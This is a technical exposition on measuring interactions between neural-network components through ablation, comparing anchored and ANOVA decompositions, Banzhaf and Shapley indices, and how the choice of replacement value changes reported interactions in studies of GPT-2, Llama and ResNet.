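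K depends on how the components' states vary together as well as on how the components interact, so it is not an average interaction contrast, though it is easy to misread as one. In the running example with C intact, suppose that A and B are always in the same state, both intact or both ablated with equal probability. The average output is 1.5. If their states were independent, it would be 2.25, so K = 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75. This equals the contrast of −3 multiplied by 0.25, the covariance of the two states. If the background distribution made the states independent, K would be zero, although A and B would be just as redundant. K can therefore be zero because two components do not interact or only because their activations do not vary together.

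### Regression on random ablations

With hundreds of components, a full factorial design has too many runs to carry out, and unlike an anchored term, even a single exact ANOVA term requires all of them. However, ANOVA terms are built from averages, which are easy to estimate from a sample of runs. A common method is to ablate a random subset of components, record the output, repeat this many times, and fit a linear regression with one coefficient per component.

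The regression estimates average effects even though the network is not linear. Fitting an additive model to the eight runs of the example, with 1 for intact and 0 for ablated, gives

v ≈ −0.75 + 1 × A + 1 × B + 2 × C

The slopes are exactly the average effects. The interactions are uncorrelated with the single effects over the background, so omitting them increases the prediction error but leaves the slopes unchanged. Game theorists call the average effects at p = 1/2 Banzhaf values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves the general result by checking that these values set the derivatives of the squared error to zero. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) starts from the same equivalence and solves the regression approximately with a small sample of the 2^n subsets. With a finite sample, the interactions add noise to the estimated slopes.

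In the example, the additive model explains 77.4% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and measured outputs. But when only C is intact, it predicts 1.25 and the network outputs 0. An additive model can therefore fit well over a background distribution even when interactions are strong enough to change the sign of a component's effect.

Adding interaction terms to such a regression can change the coefficients already in it, depending on how the components are coded. With components coded as 0 and 1, the coefficient of C is 2 in the additive model, 1 with pairs included, and 0 with the triple included as well. In the full model, it measures the effect of C with A and B ablated, which is C's dividend. With ±1 coding, it is 1 (half the average effect) in all three models. With 0/1 coding, the coefficients of the largest sets in a least-squares fit are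 always the average contrasts. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) extend this result to other keep probabilities in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, applied this regression to large image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network with 22,720 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors), they set a random 5% of the filters to zero in each run. The output was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. They fitted a separate regression for each image, using 100,000 ablation runs.

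On new random ablations of the same size, the regression's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions from ablating one filter at a time. The single-filter scores are first-order terms anchored at the intact network, so this directly compares anchored and average effects. The test favours average effects because it uses the same background distribution as the regression. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance. The rest comes from interactions and from errors in estimating more than 22,000 coefficients, and the correlation does not show how much each contributes.

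The scores were accurate enough for Shah and colleagues to choose eight filters whose ablation lowered accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Every run ablates the same number of components, so adding a constant to all the scores and adjusting the intercept leaves every fitted prediction unchanged. We can therefore tell from the runs alone which of two filters matters more, but not whether either has a positive effect. Choosing independently whether to ablate each component avoids this problem.

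*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar regression with far fewer runs to find the attention heads that a language model needs for a particular skill. It assumes that only a few heads matter, so it can use Lasso, a sparse regression method, with fewer runs than heads. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the researchers measured accuracy on 100 grade-school maths problems under 100 random ablations. Zeroing the five heads with the largest estimated effects lowered accuracy on the full test by 40.6 percentage points, averaged over three repetitions, and general language performance by only 1 point.

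Bair and colleagues treat interactions as noise, and their comparisons give some idea of how much they lose by doing so. Ablating each head separately in the intact model takes 1,024 runs, and removing the top five heads from that ranking lowered accuracy by 47.9 points. A greedy search, which remeasures all the heads after each removal, takes 5,120 runs and lowered accuracy by 55.4 points. The extra 7.5 points are consistent with some heads having larger effects once others are gone. The loss from ignoring interactions is modest for a method that needs only 100 runs. Two heads account for most of the drop in accuracy, so a method only has to rank those two highly to do well.

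Other recent work uses the additive fit mainly as a filter. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses 200 random ablations to rank 1,152 heads, and describes the additive model as a ranking heuristic rather than an assumption that heads act independently. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) combines random ablations with a small factorial design. It zeroes 32 heads in each of 256 runs, then eight heads in each of 1,024 runs, to reduce the side effects of damaging so much of the model at once. For each selected group of five heads, it then measures the effect of ablating each of the 31 nonempty subsets. Together with the intact run, these measurements are enough to compute every anchored and ANOVA term within the group.

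Butler and colleagues also estimate the interactions. Their method, ProxySPEX, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs of randomly ablated models, with every subset equally likely (p = 1/2), and then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. They applied it to attention heads in three groups of three layers in Llama 3.1 8B, using accuracy on multiple-choice history questions as the output. The squared coefficients divide the variance into single effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a markedly larger share of the variance in the deeper layers. These shares are computed from the fitted trees, so their reliability depends on how well the trees fit the ablated models' outputs.

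Whether interactions are worth estimating depends on the task. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, the model kept higher accuracy after pruning when they chose the heads with ProxySPEX than with an additive Lasso fit. Bair and colleagues found no such advantage when looking for five important maths heads. Ablating the heads chosen by their additive method with 300 runs lowered accuracy by 41.1 points, against 41.9 for ProxySPEX with 500. The comparison was uneven because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget of 5,000 runs and searched only 96 heads. The two results are still compatible, because finding a few important heads requires only a rough ranking, while pruning many requires predicting the effect of removing them all together.

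### Averaging over prompts

Most ablation results are averages over prompts, but this does not make them ANOVA effects. Even if each entry in the example's run table were an average over a million prompts, the A–B contrast would still depend on whether C is intact. Averaging over prompts sets the value of each entry, and the background distribution determines how to weight the entries.

Averaging over prompts before computing a contrast gives the same result as averaging the contrasts afterward, because a contrast involves only addition and subtraction. Variance components involve squaring, so averaging first can greatly reduce them. Suppose two heads have a contrast of +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half. At p = 1/2, their interaction contributes (2/4)² = 0.25 to the variance on every prompt, but nothing to the variance of the averaged table. Shah and colleagues fit each image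 separately, which preserves such differences, while Bair and colleagues average accuracy over the problems before fitting. A report of variance components should state whether averaging came before or after the decomposition.

Researchers also apply ANOVA to prompts. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts that name a period between two months and then ask for the end of an equally long period starting in a third month. They varied the three months independently and decomposed the activation at the last token into an average, a term for each month, a term for each pair of months, and a term for all three together. Because activations are vectors, the variance split uses squared lengths instead of squared numbers.

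In Llama 3.1 8B, the term for the first two months reflected the number of months between them, and its share of the variance peaked at layer 15. The three-month term became organized by the correct answer around layer 18, as its share rose sharply. Subtracting the two-month term from the activation caused a large drop in accuracy around layers 15 to 17, and subtracting the three-month term caused a large drop from layer 18 onwards.

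These are interactions between words in the prompt, averaged over other possible words. They show that the model combines the first two months, but not which heads do the combining or whether one head could replace another. If a single head did all the combining, the words could interact strongly while the effects of ablating heads were additive. Ablation effects can also interact when the words don't, since two redundant heads can both copy the same word.

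## Converting one decomposition into the other, and when they agree

If every component is either intact or ablated, the full set of anchored terms determines the run table, and so does the full set of ANOVA terms. We can therefore convert one decomposition into the other without new runs.

### Freezing and averaging as projections

Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2009) showed in *On decompositions of multivariate functions* that both decompositions are cases of one general formula. The formula starts with one operation per component that removes that component from the function. For example, P_A turns a function of A, B and C into a function of B and C only. It must leave any function that does not depend on A unchanged. The operations must also commute, meaning that removing A and then B gives the same result as removing B and then A. These operations are called commuting projections.

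To find the term for a set U, we first remove every component outside U. Then, for each component in U, we subtract what would remain if we removed that component too. If I is the operation that changes nothing, the pair term in the running example is

term(AB) = (I − P_A)(I − P_B) P_C f = P_C f − P_A P_C f − P_B P_C f + P_A P_B P_C f

These are the four outputs in the anchored pair term when each P freezes its component at the anchor, and the four averages in the ANOVA pair term when each P averages over an independent background.

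The theorem doesn't require the same treatment for every component. If we freeze A and B in the ablated state and average over C at p = 1/2, the AB term in the intact network is the average of +1 and −3, which is −1. The earlier table lists this average contrast beside the ANOVA term of −0.25. Each average contrast in that table comes from a different mixture of freezing and averaging, with the set's own components frozen and the others averaged, so the contrasts don't add up to the network's output.

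### The ANOVA term as an average over anchors

We can also get an ANOVA term by keeping the target fixed and averaging the anchored term over anchors drawn from the background distribution. An anchored term is a sum of outputs with fixed signs, so its average is the same signed sum of the average outputs, which is the ANOVA formula. We therefore get the same result whether we average before Möbius inversion, as in the earlier table, or after it.

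In the running example at p = 1/2, all eight anchors are equally likely. The target is the intact network. In six of the anchors, A or B is intact, so the anchored AB term is zero. In the other two, both are ablated, and the term is +1 with C ablated and −3 with C intact. The mean over all eight is −2/8 = −0.25, which equals the ANOVA term.

The earlier division by 2^|S| at p = 1/2 is one case of a general rule. An anchor contributes to the term for S only if it has every member of S ablated, and this has probability (1 − p)^|S|. Therefore

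ANOVA term of S in the intact network = (1 − p)^|S| × average contrast of S

Marichal and Mathonet write the output as a sum over all sets of components. The term for a set S is its average contrast multiplied by (x − p) for each member, where x is 1 if the member is intact and 0 if it is ablated. An intact member therefore contributes a factor of 1 − p, and an ablated member a factor of −p. Since (x − p)² averages p(1 − p), the variance component of S is its squared average contrast times (p(1 − p))^|S|.

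These scales can differ greatly. At p = 0.95, the average A–B contrast is 0.95 × (−3) + 0.05 × 1 = −2.8. The ANOVA term for AB is only −0.007 in the intact network but −2.53 in the fully ablated one, and it accounts for 7.6% of the variance. The redundancy is strong but rarely affects the output, because the background rarely ablates both heads. Anyone comparing two published interactions should first check that both are contrasts, or that both are terms evaluated in the same state.

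### From dividends to any keep probability

With the ablated reference, only the dividends of sets containing both heads affect the A–B contrast. These are +1 for AB and −4 for ABC. The ABC dividend counts only when C is intact, so if C is intact with probability p, the average contrast is 1 − 4p.

The same argument works for any number of components. The dividend of a larger set T enters the contrast of S only when all the other members of T are intact. With independent ablations this has probability p^(|T| − |S|), so

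average contrast of S = sum over all sets T containing S of dividend(T) × p^(|T| − |S|)

Marichal and Mathonet prove a more general version in which each component has its own keep probability. The product of the keep probabilities of T's members outside S then replaces the power of p. The keep probabilities of S's members do not appear, so the A–B contrast depends only on how often C is intact, and the A–C contrast depends only on how often B is intact.

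| Keep probability p | A–B contrast: 1 − 4p | A–C contrast: 3 − 4p | Effect of A: 4p − 4p² | Effect of C: 6p − 4p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablated reference) | +1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | **0** | +2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3/4 | −2 | **0** | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 (intact reference) | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The A–B contrast changes sign at p = 1/4 and the A–C contrast at p = 3/4. Between these values, A and B are redundant on average while A and C are synergistic, which fits the description of A and B as heads that both depend on C. Below 1/4, every pair is synergistic, because in a mostly ablated network a head has no effect on its own. Above 3/4, every pair has a negative contrast, including A and C. When B is intact, adding A alone gives an output of 1 and adding C alone gives 3, but adding both gives only 3.

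Both pair contrasts fall by 4 as p goes from 0 to 1 because the three-way contrast is −4. More generally, the rate at which a set's contrast changes with p is the sum of the average contrasts of all sets formed by adding one component to it. Large higher-order interactions therefore make lower-order interactions sensitive to the choice of background.

Marichal and Mathonet illustrate this with majority voting among three players, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The contrast between any two players is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the third is present. It is +1 when the third is always absent, because both players are necessary, and −1 when the third is always present, because either is enough. At p = 1/2 it is zero. If a network needed any two of three heads, an experiment that ablated each head with probability 1/2 would find no average interaction between any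 pair.

We can also start from average contrasts instead of dividends. To go from keep probability p to another value q, we use

contrast of S at q = sum over all sets T containing S of (contrast of T at p) × (q − p)^(|T| − |S|)

At p = 1/2, the A–B contrast is −1 and the three-way contrast is −4. The conversion gives −1 − 4 × 1/2 = −3 at q = 1 and −1 + 4 × 1/2 = +1 at q = 0, which are the values for the two usual anchors. Converting the contrast of a set S also requires the contrasts of all larger sets containing S. If a paper reports only pair interactions at p = 1/2, readers cannot work out the pair interactions in the intact network unless they assume the higher-order contrasts are zero.

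### The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices

In game theory, the average contrast over backgrounds at p = 1/2 is called the Banzhaf interaction index, which extends the Banzhaf value from single players to sets. Averaging the contrast uniformly over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley interaction index. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) proves this for sets of any size.

If T contains S and has k more members, its dividend has weight 1/2^k in the Banzhaf index of S and 1/(k + 1), the average of p^k over p from 0 to 1, in the Shapley index. The weights are equal when k is 0 or 1, and only one head lies outside each pair, so both indices give −1 for A–B and +1 for A–C. They differ for single heads. A has a Banzhaf value of 1 and a Shapley value of 2/3, and C has 2 and 5/3. The three Shapley values add up to 3, the difference between the fully ablated and fully intact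 networks, while the Banzhaf values add up to 4.

In larger studies, the two indices average over quite different networks. For a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the number of the other 142 heads left intact at p = 1/2 is nearly always between 53 and 89, so the Banzhaf index depends almost entirely on networks with about half their heads ablated. The Shapley index gives equal weight to every number of intact heads from 0 to 142. Neither index is a good substitute for the contrast in the intact model if the interaction depends strongly on which other components are intact.

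In the geometric description in *Faith-Shap* (2022), the components' keep probabilities are coordinates in a cube. The Shapley index averages over the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal, and the Banzhaf index averages over the whole cube. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) interprets such averages as a way to handle unknown probabilities. On this reading, the Shapley index fits a single unknown probability shared by all components, while the Banzhaf index fits a separate unknown probability for each. Sharing an unknown probability p makes the components' states dependent, because finding one component intact makes a high p more likely. If p is uniform, two components are both intact a third of the time, rather than a quarter as they would be if independent. The Shapley index therefore does not come from an ANOVA decomposition with an independent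 background.

The average contrast is a polynomial in p, so a few well-chosen values of p are enough to compute its average over p exactly. Wettenstein and colleagues use this to compute Shapley interactions in ensembles of decision trees, where eight values are enough to reach the limits of computer precision. They also give a rule for how many values guarantee an exact answer. By that rule, five values are enough for pairs in a ten-component ablation study, provided that the average contrast at each value is exact.

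### Cases of agreement

The two decompositions agree on interactions if the output is additive, meaning a constant plus a separate contribution from each component. Freezing or averaging a component A then replaces its contribution with a constant, so after the subtractions, the terms for pairs and larger sets are all zero. The effect of switching A on is also the same in both. The single-component terms can differ by a constant, because the anchored decomposition measures A's contribution from its value at the anchor and the ANOVA decomposition measures it from its average.

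Goda (2018), in *On the separability of multivariate functions*, turns this into a test that works with any choice of commuting projections. In its anchored form, a function of n components is additive exactly when, for every state x,

f(x) + (n − 1) × f(anchor) = sum over components of f(that component as in x, the rest at the anchor)

In the running example with the ablated anchor, the left side for the intact state is 3 + 2 × 0 = 3 and the right side is 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the function is not additive. With the intact anchor, this test applies the quick check that MacLeod and colleagues suggest to every set of ablations instead of one.

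Even when the output is not additive, the contrast of a set S is the same in every background if all larger sets containing S have zero dividends, because only the dividend of S then remains in the keep-probability formula. This is why the ABC contrast is −4 at every p. If a network has no interactions above pairs, its pair contrasts do not depend on the reference, although its ANOVA terms still include the factor (1 − p)^|S|. An average contrast that stays constant as p varies doesn't guarantee that the contrast is the same in every background. If ABC had a dividend of +2 and ABD a dividend of −2, they would cancel in the average A–B contrast at every p, but the contrast in a particular run would still depend on which of C and D were intact.

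Average contrasts also approach the intact-reference contrasts as p approaches 1, and the ablated-reference contrasts as p approaches 0, because the other components are then almost always all intact or all ablated. With many components, p must be very close to 1 before the others are usually all intact. Shah and colleagues ablated 5% of the filters in ResNet-50, or 1,136 filters in each run. For a pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the chance that all 142 other heads are intact at p = 0.95 is only about 0.07%. The average contrast may still be close to the intact one if few of the other heads affect the pair.

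With continuous activations, the two decompositions can agree exactly even far from these limits. Suppose the output is affine in each activation (a constant plus a linear term when the others are fixed). Averaging over an activation then gives the same result as setting it to its mean. If the components are also independent, an anchored decomposition with every component anchored at its mean gives exactly the ANOVA terms. In the earlier product example, f(x, y) = xy with means of 1 and 2, the anchored interaction at x = 3 and y = 5 is 15 − 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 6, the same as the ANOVA interaction. With a covariance of 1, the anchored interaction would still be 6, but the generalized Wick interaction would fall to 5.

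Language models do not generally meet the affine condition, because attention, the MLPs and the rescaling of the residual stream are all nonlinear. So replacing a head's activation with its mean is not the same as averaging the output over resampled activations, even when the heads are independent.

But a run table always meets the condition if we write it as a polynomial in variables that are 1 for intact and 0 for ablated. The ANOVA decomposition at keep probability p is the anchored decomposition of that polynomial, with every variable equal to p at the anchor. Raising p from 0 to 1 moves the anchor from the ablated state to the intact one. The anchors in between exist only in the polynomial. Multiplying each head's activation by p would produce a real intermediate state of the network, but its output would usually differ from the polynomial's value at that anchor.

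The two decompositions are also identical for a product of separate functions of independent components if every factor equals its mean at the anchor. Freezing a component replaces its factor with the factor's value at the anchor, and averaging replaces it with the factor's mean. The anchor need not be the mean activation. If one factor is x² and x is uniform between 0 and 1, the factor's mean is 1/3, so the anchor has to be about x = 0.577 rather than the mean of x, 0.5. An ordinary on/off ablation has no suitable anchor, because the mean of a factor that takes two different values lies strictly between them.

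### Interactions that no reference can remove

The choice of reference can change the size and sign of an interaction, but it cannot create an unnecessary one. Kuo and colleagues proved that their decompositions are minimal, meaning that if the output can be written as a sum in which no term depends on both A and B, then the terms for AB and for all larger sets containing A and B are zero for every choice of projections.

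Each part of the assumed sum lacks either A or B. If a part lacks A, P_A leaves it unchanged, so I − P_A maps it to zero. Likewise, I − P_B maps any part that lacks B to zero. To get the term for any set containing both A and B, we apply both I − P_A and I − P_B to the sum, so every part vanishes and the term is zero.

Once the output measure and replacement values are fixed, whether two components interact at all does not depend on the reference. A single state with a nonzero A–B contrast shows that they do, and the same holds for groups of components. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a contrast of +2.52 between the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118. No sum of a separate effect for each group can reproduce this contrast. Every anchored decomposition of the 144 heads between the intact and ablated states, and every ANOVA decomposition with p strictly between 0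 and 1, must therefore contain at least one nonzero term with heads from both groups. The four measurements used to compute the contrast do not show which heads those are.

Showing that two components do not interact is much harder. In the running example at p = 1/4, the ANOVA term for AB is zero, but A and B still interact through ABC. Ruling out an interaction requires every term containing both components to be zero, which is equivalent to the A–B contrast being zero in all 2^(n − 2) states of the other components. The theorem also does not cover small interactions. A contrast that is close to zero from one anchor may be large from another.

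### Mean squares of anchored terms

Squaring the contrasts before averaging prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling. Liu and Owen (2006), in *Estimating Mean Dimensionality of Analysis of Variance Decompositions*, proved an identity that connects these squares to the ANOVA variance components. We draw both the anchor and the target independently from the background distribution and compute the anchored term for a set u. Then

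average of (anchored term of u)² = 2^|u| × (total variance components of u and all its supersets)

For A and B at p = 1/2, the variance components are 1/16 for AB and 1/4 for ABC, so the right-hand side is 4 × (1/16 + 1/4) = 1.25. Computing the left-hand side from the contrasts gives the same value. The anchored term is nonzero only if the anchor and target differ in both A and B, which happens a quarter of the time. Its square is then 1 if C is ablated in the anchor and 9 if C is intact, which averages to 5, so the mean square over all cases is 5/4 = 1.25.

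The identity holds because any ANOVA term that lacks a member of u cancels in the alternating sum. Each remaining term appears 2^|u| times, each time with a different combination of anchor and target states for the members of u. These copies are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) calls the total on the right, without the factor 2^|u|, the superset importance of u. If every state has nonzero probability under the background, the superset importance of A and B is zero exactly when no term containing both is needed. At p = 1/4, where the average A–B contrast is zero, it is 0.105, or 12% of the output's variance, and all of it comes from ABC. The measure has no sign, so it cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy. It also does not show whether the interaction involves only the pair or other components too.

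For a pair, each draw takes four runs. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, prove a related identity that needs only three. We start from a random state, redraw only A's state and record the change in output, then return to the starting state and do the same for B. The covariance of the two changes is the superset importance of the pair. In the running example at p = 1/2, it is 1/16 + 1/4 = 0.3125. The saving grows with the size of the set. For a set of four, a similar method of Owen's takes seven runs per draw instead of 16.

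The squared version can be worth the extra runs because every draw gives zero when A and B do not interact, apart from rounding errors and any randomness in the measurement. The products that make up the covariance can be positive or negative in individual draws even without an interaction, and average to zero only over many draws. Owen cites a comparison by Fruth and colleagues in which the squared version performed best of four estimators.

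## Choosing the replacement value, and how it changes the interactions reported

All the conversions between decompositions start from a finished run table, whose entries depend on the replacement value. Replacing head outputs with zeros gives a different table from replacing them with averages, and no choice of reference or keep probability turns one table into the other.

### What each replacement removes and keeps

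We can split a component's activation on a prompt into its average over many prompts and a deviation specific to that prompt. Zero replacement removes both, while mean replacement removes only the deviation. Mean replacement therefore has no effect on a head that outputs the same vector on every prompt, although setting that head to zero may hurt the model's performance a lot.

Resample replacement gives later layers an activation from a random other prompt, which is of ordinary size but carries information about the wrong text. Paired-counterfactual replacement takes the activation from a prompt that differs from the original in one chosen respect, such as which of two names appears twice, so it removes only what the component does differently on the two prompts.

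Optimal-constant replacement, which Li and Janson proposed in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024), uses the constant that minimizes the model's loss, or prediction error. Like the mean, it removes all variation between prompts. It raises the loss no more than zero or the overall mean would on the data used to fit it, because both are among the constants considered.

| Replacement value | Component's average output | Variation between prompts |
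|---|---|---|
| Zero | removed | removed |
| Mean | kept | removed |
| Resample | kept on average | swapped for another prompt's |
| Paired counterfactual | kept if both prompts share it | changed only where the two prompts differ |
| Optimal constant | replaced by the fitted constant | removed |

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) use "resample ablation" for what the table lists as a paired counterfactual. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) calls the same operation "interchange ablation".

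The copying task in Makou and colleagues' study shows how narrow a paired counterfactual can be. The prompt contains five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again, after which the model has to predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces only the second copy of the five tokens. Activations in this kind of transformer don't depend on later tokens, so every component has the same activation on both prompts at all positions before the second copy. An anchored term is zero whenever one of its components has the same activation on both prompts, so only components that respond to the repetition can appear in an interaction.

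A mean depends on which prompts go into it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, average over the whole pretraining distribution. Li and Subramani average over the corrupted prompts for one task, separately at each token position. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, study sentiment in ordinary Indonesian text, where sentences have no obvious counterfactual. They average over equal numbers of examples from each class so that the mean does not lean towards one answer.

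In the running example, the choice of replacement value can change the sign of an interaction. Suppose C sends the same signal on every prompt of the task, and an experimenter replaces C with its mean over those prompts while still setting A and B to zero. The signal stays in place, so the "C ablated" row of the run table becomes identical to the "C intact" row. The A–B contrast in the "C ablated" row changes from +1 to −3, matching the "C intact" row, and the three-way contrast changes from −4 to 0. Replacing C with its mean over prompts that lack the signal could restore the original values.

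### The pair term of a product

Suppose the output is the product of two activations, f = x₁ × x₂, and their values on the current prompt are 3 and 2. If the replacement values are r₁ and r₂, the anchored pair term is

3 × 2 − 3 × r₂ − r₁ × 2 + r₁ × r₂ = (3 − r₁) × (2 − r₂)

| Replacement values | Pair term |
|---|---|
| zero: (0, 0) | 3 × 2 = **6** |
| mean, if the means are (1, 1) | 2 × 1 = **2** |
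| mean, if the means are (4, 1) | −1 × 1 = **−1** |

Replacing with zero gives an interaction of 6 whatever the means are. If both means are 1, the activations, written as mean plus deviation, are 1 + 2 and 1 + 1. Their product is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. The product of the means contributes 1, the first mean times the second deviation contributes 1, and the second mean times the first deviation contributes 2. The product of the deviations contributes the remaining 2, which is the whole interaction that mean replacement gives.

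With means of (4, 1), the first activation is below its average on this prompt and the second is above. Restoring x₁ from 4 to 3 lowers the output by 1 when x₂ is at its mean and by 2 when x₂ is at its actual value, so the contrast is −1. The contrast is negative only because the two deviations have opposite signs. It does not indicate redundancy, as a negative contrast normally would, because neither factor of a product can stand in for the other. The labels "redundant" and "synergistic" make sense when ablation removes a contribution, which replacing an activation with a larger one does not do.

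Averaging over prompts widens the gap between the two replacements. If each activation in a product is replaced with its mean over the same prompts, the average pair term is the average of (x₁ − mean) × (x₂ − mean), which is the covariance of the two activations. This is zero if they vary independently, so a researcher would find no interaction between the two factors. For the same independent activations, replacing with zeros makes the average pair term equal to the average product, which is 1 if both means are 1.

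### Why mean ablation and ANOVA differ

Mean ablation gives the ANOVA terms when the components are independent and the output is affine in each activation, as it is for x₁ × x₂. It generally does not when equal steps in an activation produce unequal steps in the output.

Take f = x₁² × x₂ with the same targets, (3, 2), means of (1, 1) and a variance of 4 for x₁. Replacing with zero gives a pair term of 9 × 2 = 18, and replacing with the mean gives (9 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 8. ANOVA subtracts the mean of x₁² instead of the squared mean of x₁. The mean of x₁² is the squared mean plus the variance, 1 + 4 = 5, so the ANOVA pair term is (9 − 5) × (2 − 1) = 4.

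For any smooth function g of one activation,

average of g(x) ≈ g(mean) + ½ × g″(mean) × variance

where g″, the second derivative, measures curvature. Mean replacement keeps the first part and loses the second. The error therefore grows with both the curvature and the amount that the activation varies, and it disappears if either is zero.

Resampling recovers the ANOVA term only when averaged over many draws. Suppose x₁ is equally likely to be −1 or 3 and x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, which fits the means and variance above. If we draw the two replacements independently, the pair term (9 − r₁²) × (2 − r₂) is 16 in a quarter of the draws and 0 in the rest. The average is 4, but no single draw gives it. An experiment that draws one replacement for each head and keeps it throughout computes an anchored decomposition with a randomly chosen anchor.

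Optimal constants can also reproduce the ANOVA term in this example. If the loss is the squared change in output, the best constant for x₁ is √5, about 2.24, and the best constant for x₂ is its mean, so the pair term is (9 − 5) × (2 − 1) = 4. This works because the function is a product of separate factors. In general, the best constant for one component depends on the state of the others, so an experimenter has to fit the constants first and then hold them fixed for all four runs of a contrast.

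#### Activation functions

MLP neurons are one source of curvature. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of this function. Suppose two heads each send 0 or 1 to a neuron with equal probability, and the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The neuron is an AND gate, since it outputs 1 if both heads send 1, and 0 otherwise.

When both heads send 1, replacing them with zero gives a pair term of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Replacing each with its mean of 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, and ANOVA gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. Mean replacement therefore shows no interaction between the two inputs of an AND gate, because the neuron's bend lies at the mean state and the four runs cover only the straight part above it.

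#### Layer normalization

Another source is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream by its overall size. GPT-2 applies it before every attention layer, every MLP and the logits. Suppose a head writes an amount x in the direction of the answer, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to that direction and has length 4. After rescaling, the part in the answer direction is proportional to x / √(x² + 16). If x is 0 or 6 equally often, replacing it with its mean of 3 gives 0.60, but averaging the rescaled values for 0 and 6 gives 0.42.

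Rescaling also makes heads interact when nothing else connects them, because each head's output changes the factor that multiplies the others. Replacing a head's output with zero usually shrinks the stream, so rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Replacing it with its mean has a weaker effect of the same kind, because deviations in different directions cancel in the average, which makes the mean shorter than a typical activation. Resampled activations have the usual size on average.

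Gong and colleagues measured how much the rescaling in layer normalization contributes to the interactions of the backup heads in the IOI circuit. They recorded the scale of every layer normalization in the intact GPT-2 small and reused those scales in the ablated runs, which makes the rescaling step linear. With the scales frozen, the growth in the documented backups' effect after the removal of the name movers fell from 0.076 to 0.062, so 81% of it remained. The other heads' average growth fell more, from about zero to −0.030. Freezing the scales also raised the AUC for recovering the backups from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling therefore accounts for some of the measured interaction, but most of the backups' growth has another cause.

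### Experiments with more than one replacement value

Most experiments that compare replacement values measure total effects, meaning how much the output changes when researchers ablate a set of components. Two replacement values can give similar total effects but different interactions, because an interaction is a difference between total effects. Suppose one replacement value gives damage of 1.0 for ablating either of two heads alone and 2.3 for ablating both, so the interaction is +0.3. If another replacement value gives 1.1 for either head alone and 2.1 for both, each total changes by 10% or less, but the interaction becomes −0.1.

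#### A test that includes interactions

Gong and colleagues come closest to comparing interactions directly. Their conditional score, the growth in a head's effect once the name movers are gone, includes interactions of every order. They computed it with four replacement values:

- zero
- the head's mean over 96 IOI prompts and all token positions
- one activation drawn from those prompts and positions
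- one draw of Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation in each dimension

For each head, they used the same random draws with and without the name movers, so that a change in the replacement value could not be mistaken for growth in the head's effect.

| AUC for recovering the backups | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
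| Conditional score | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The conditional score works well with all four replacement values, and its worst result is far better than single ablation's best. Single ablation depends much more on the replacement value and does worst with zeros. One possible reason is that setting a head to zero also removes its average output, so zeroing heads unrelated to the task does enough damage to rank them above the dormant backups.

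This is good evidence that researchers can find these backups with any of the four values, but much weaker evidence that the interactions themselves stay the same. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so every score could double without changing it. The score also compares sizes of effects, so it cannot detect a change in the sign of an interaction. Gong and colleagues ran the test on only one circuit in one model.

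#### Tests of total effects

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that circuit scores depend on the ablation method. Later studies have often repeated their main tests with a second replacement value.

Li and Subramani asked whether the circuit for one task matters more for that task than for others. They studied six tasks in five models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, and ablated each task's circuit with zeros and then with means. For circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, circuit and task. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuits.

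Their main conclusion held under both replacements. Ablating a task's own head-and-MLP circuit did about as much damage to the task as ablating another task's circuit, while neuron circuits were much more specific. But with one method of finding neuron circuits, changing the replacement raised the extra damage from ablating a task's own circuit from 29.4 to 36.1 percentage points on average, and from 19.9 to 32.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. These are total effects on accuracy, and the study did not measure interactions between components.

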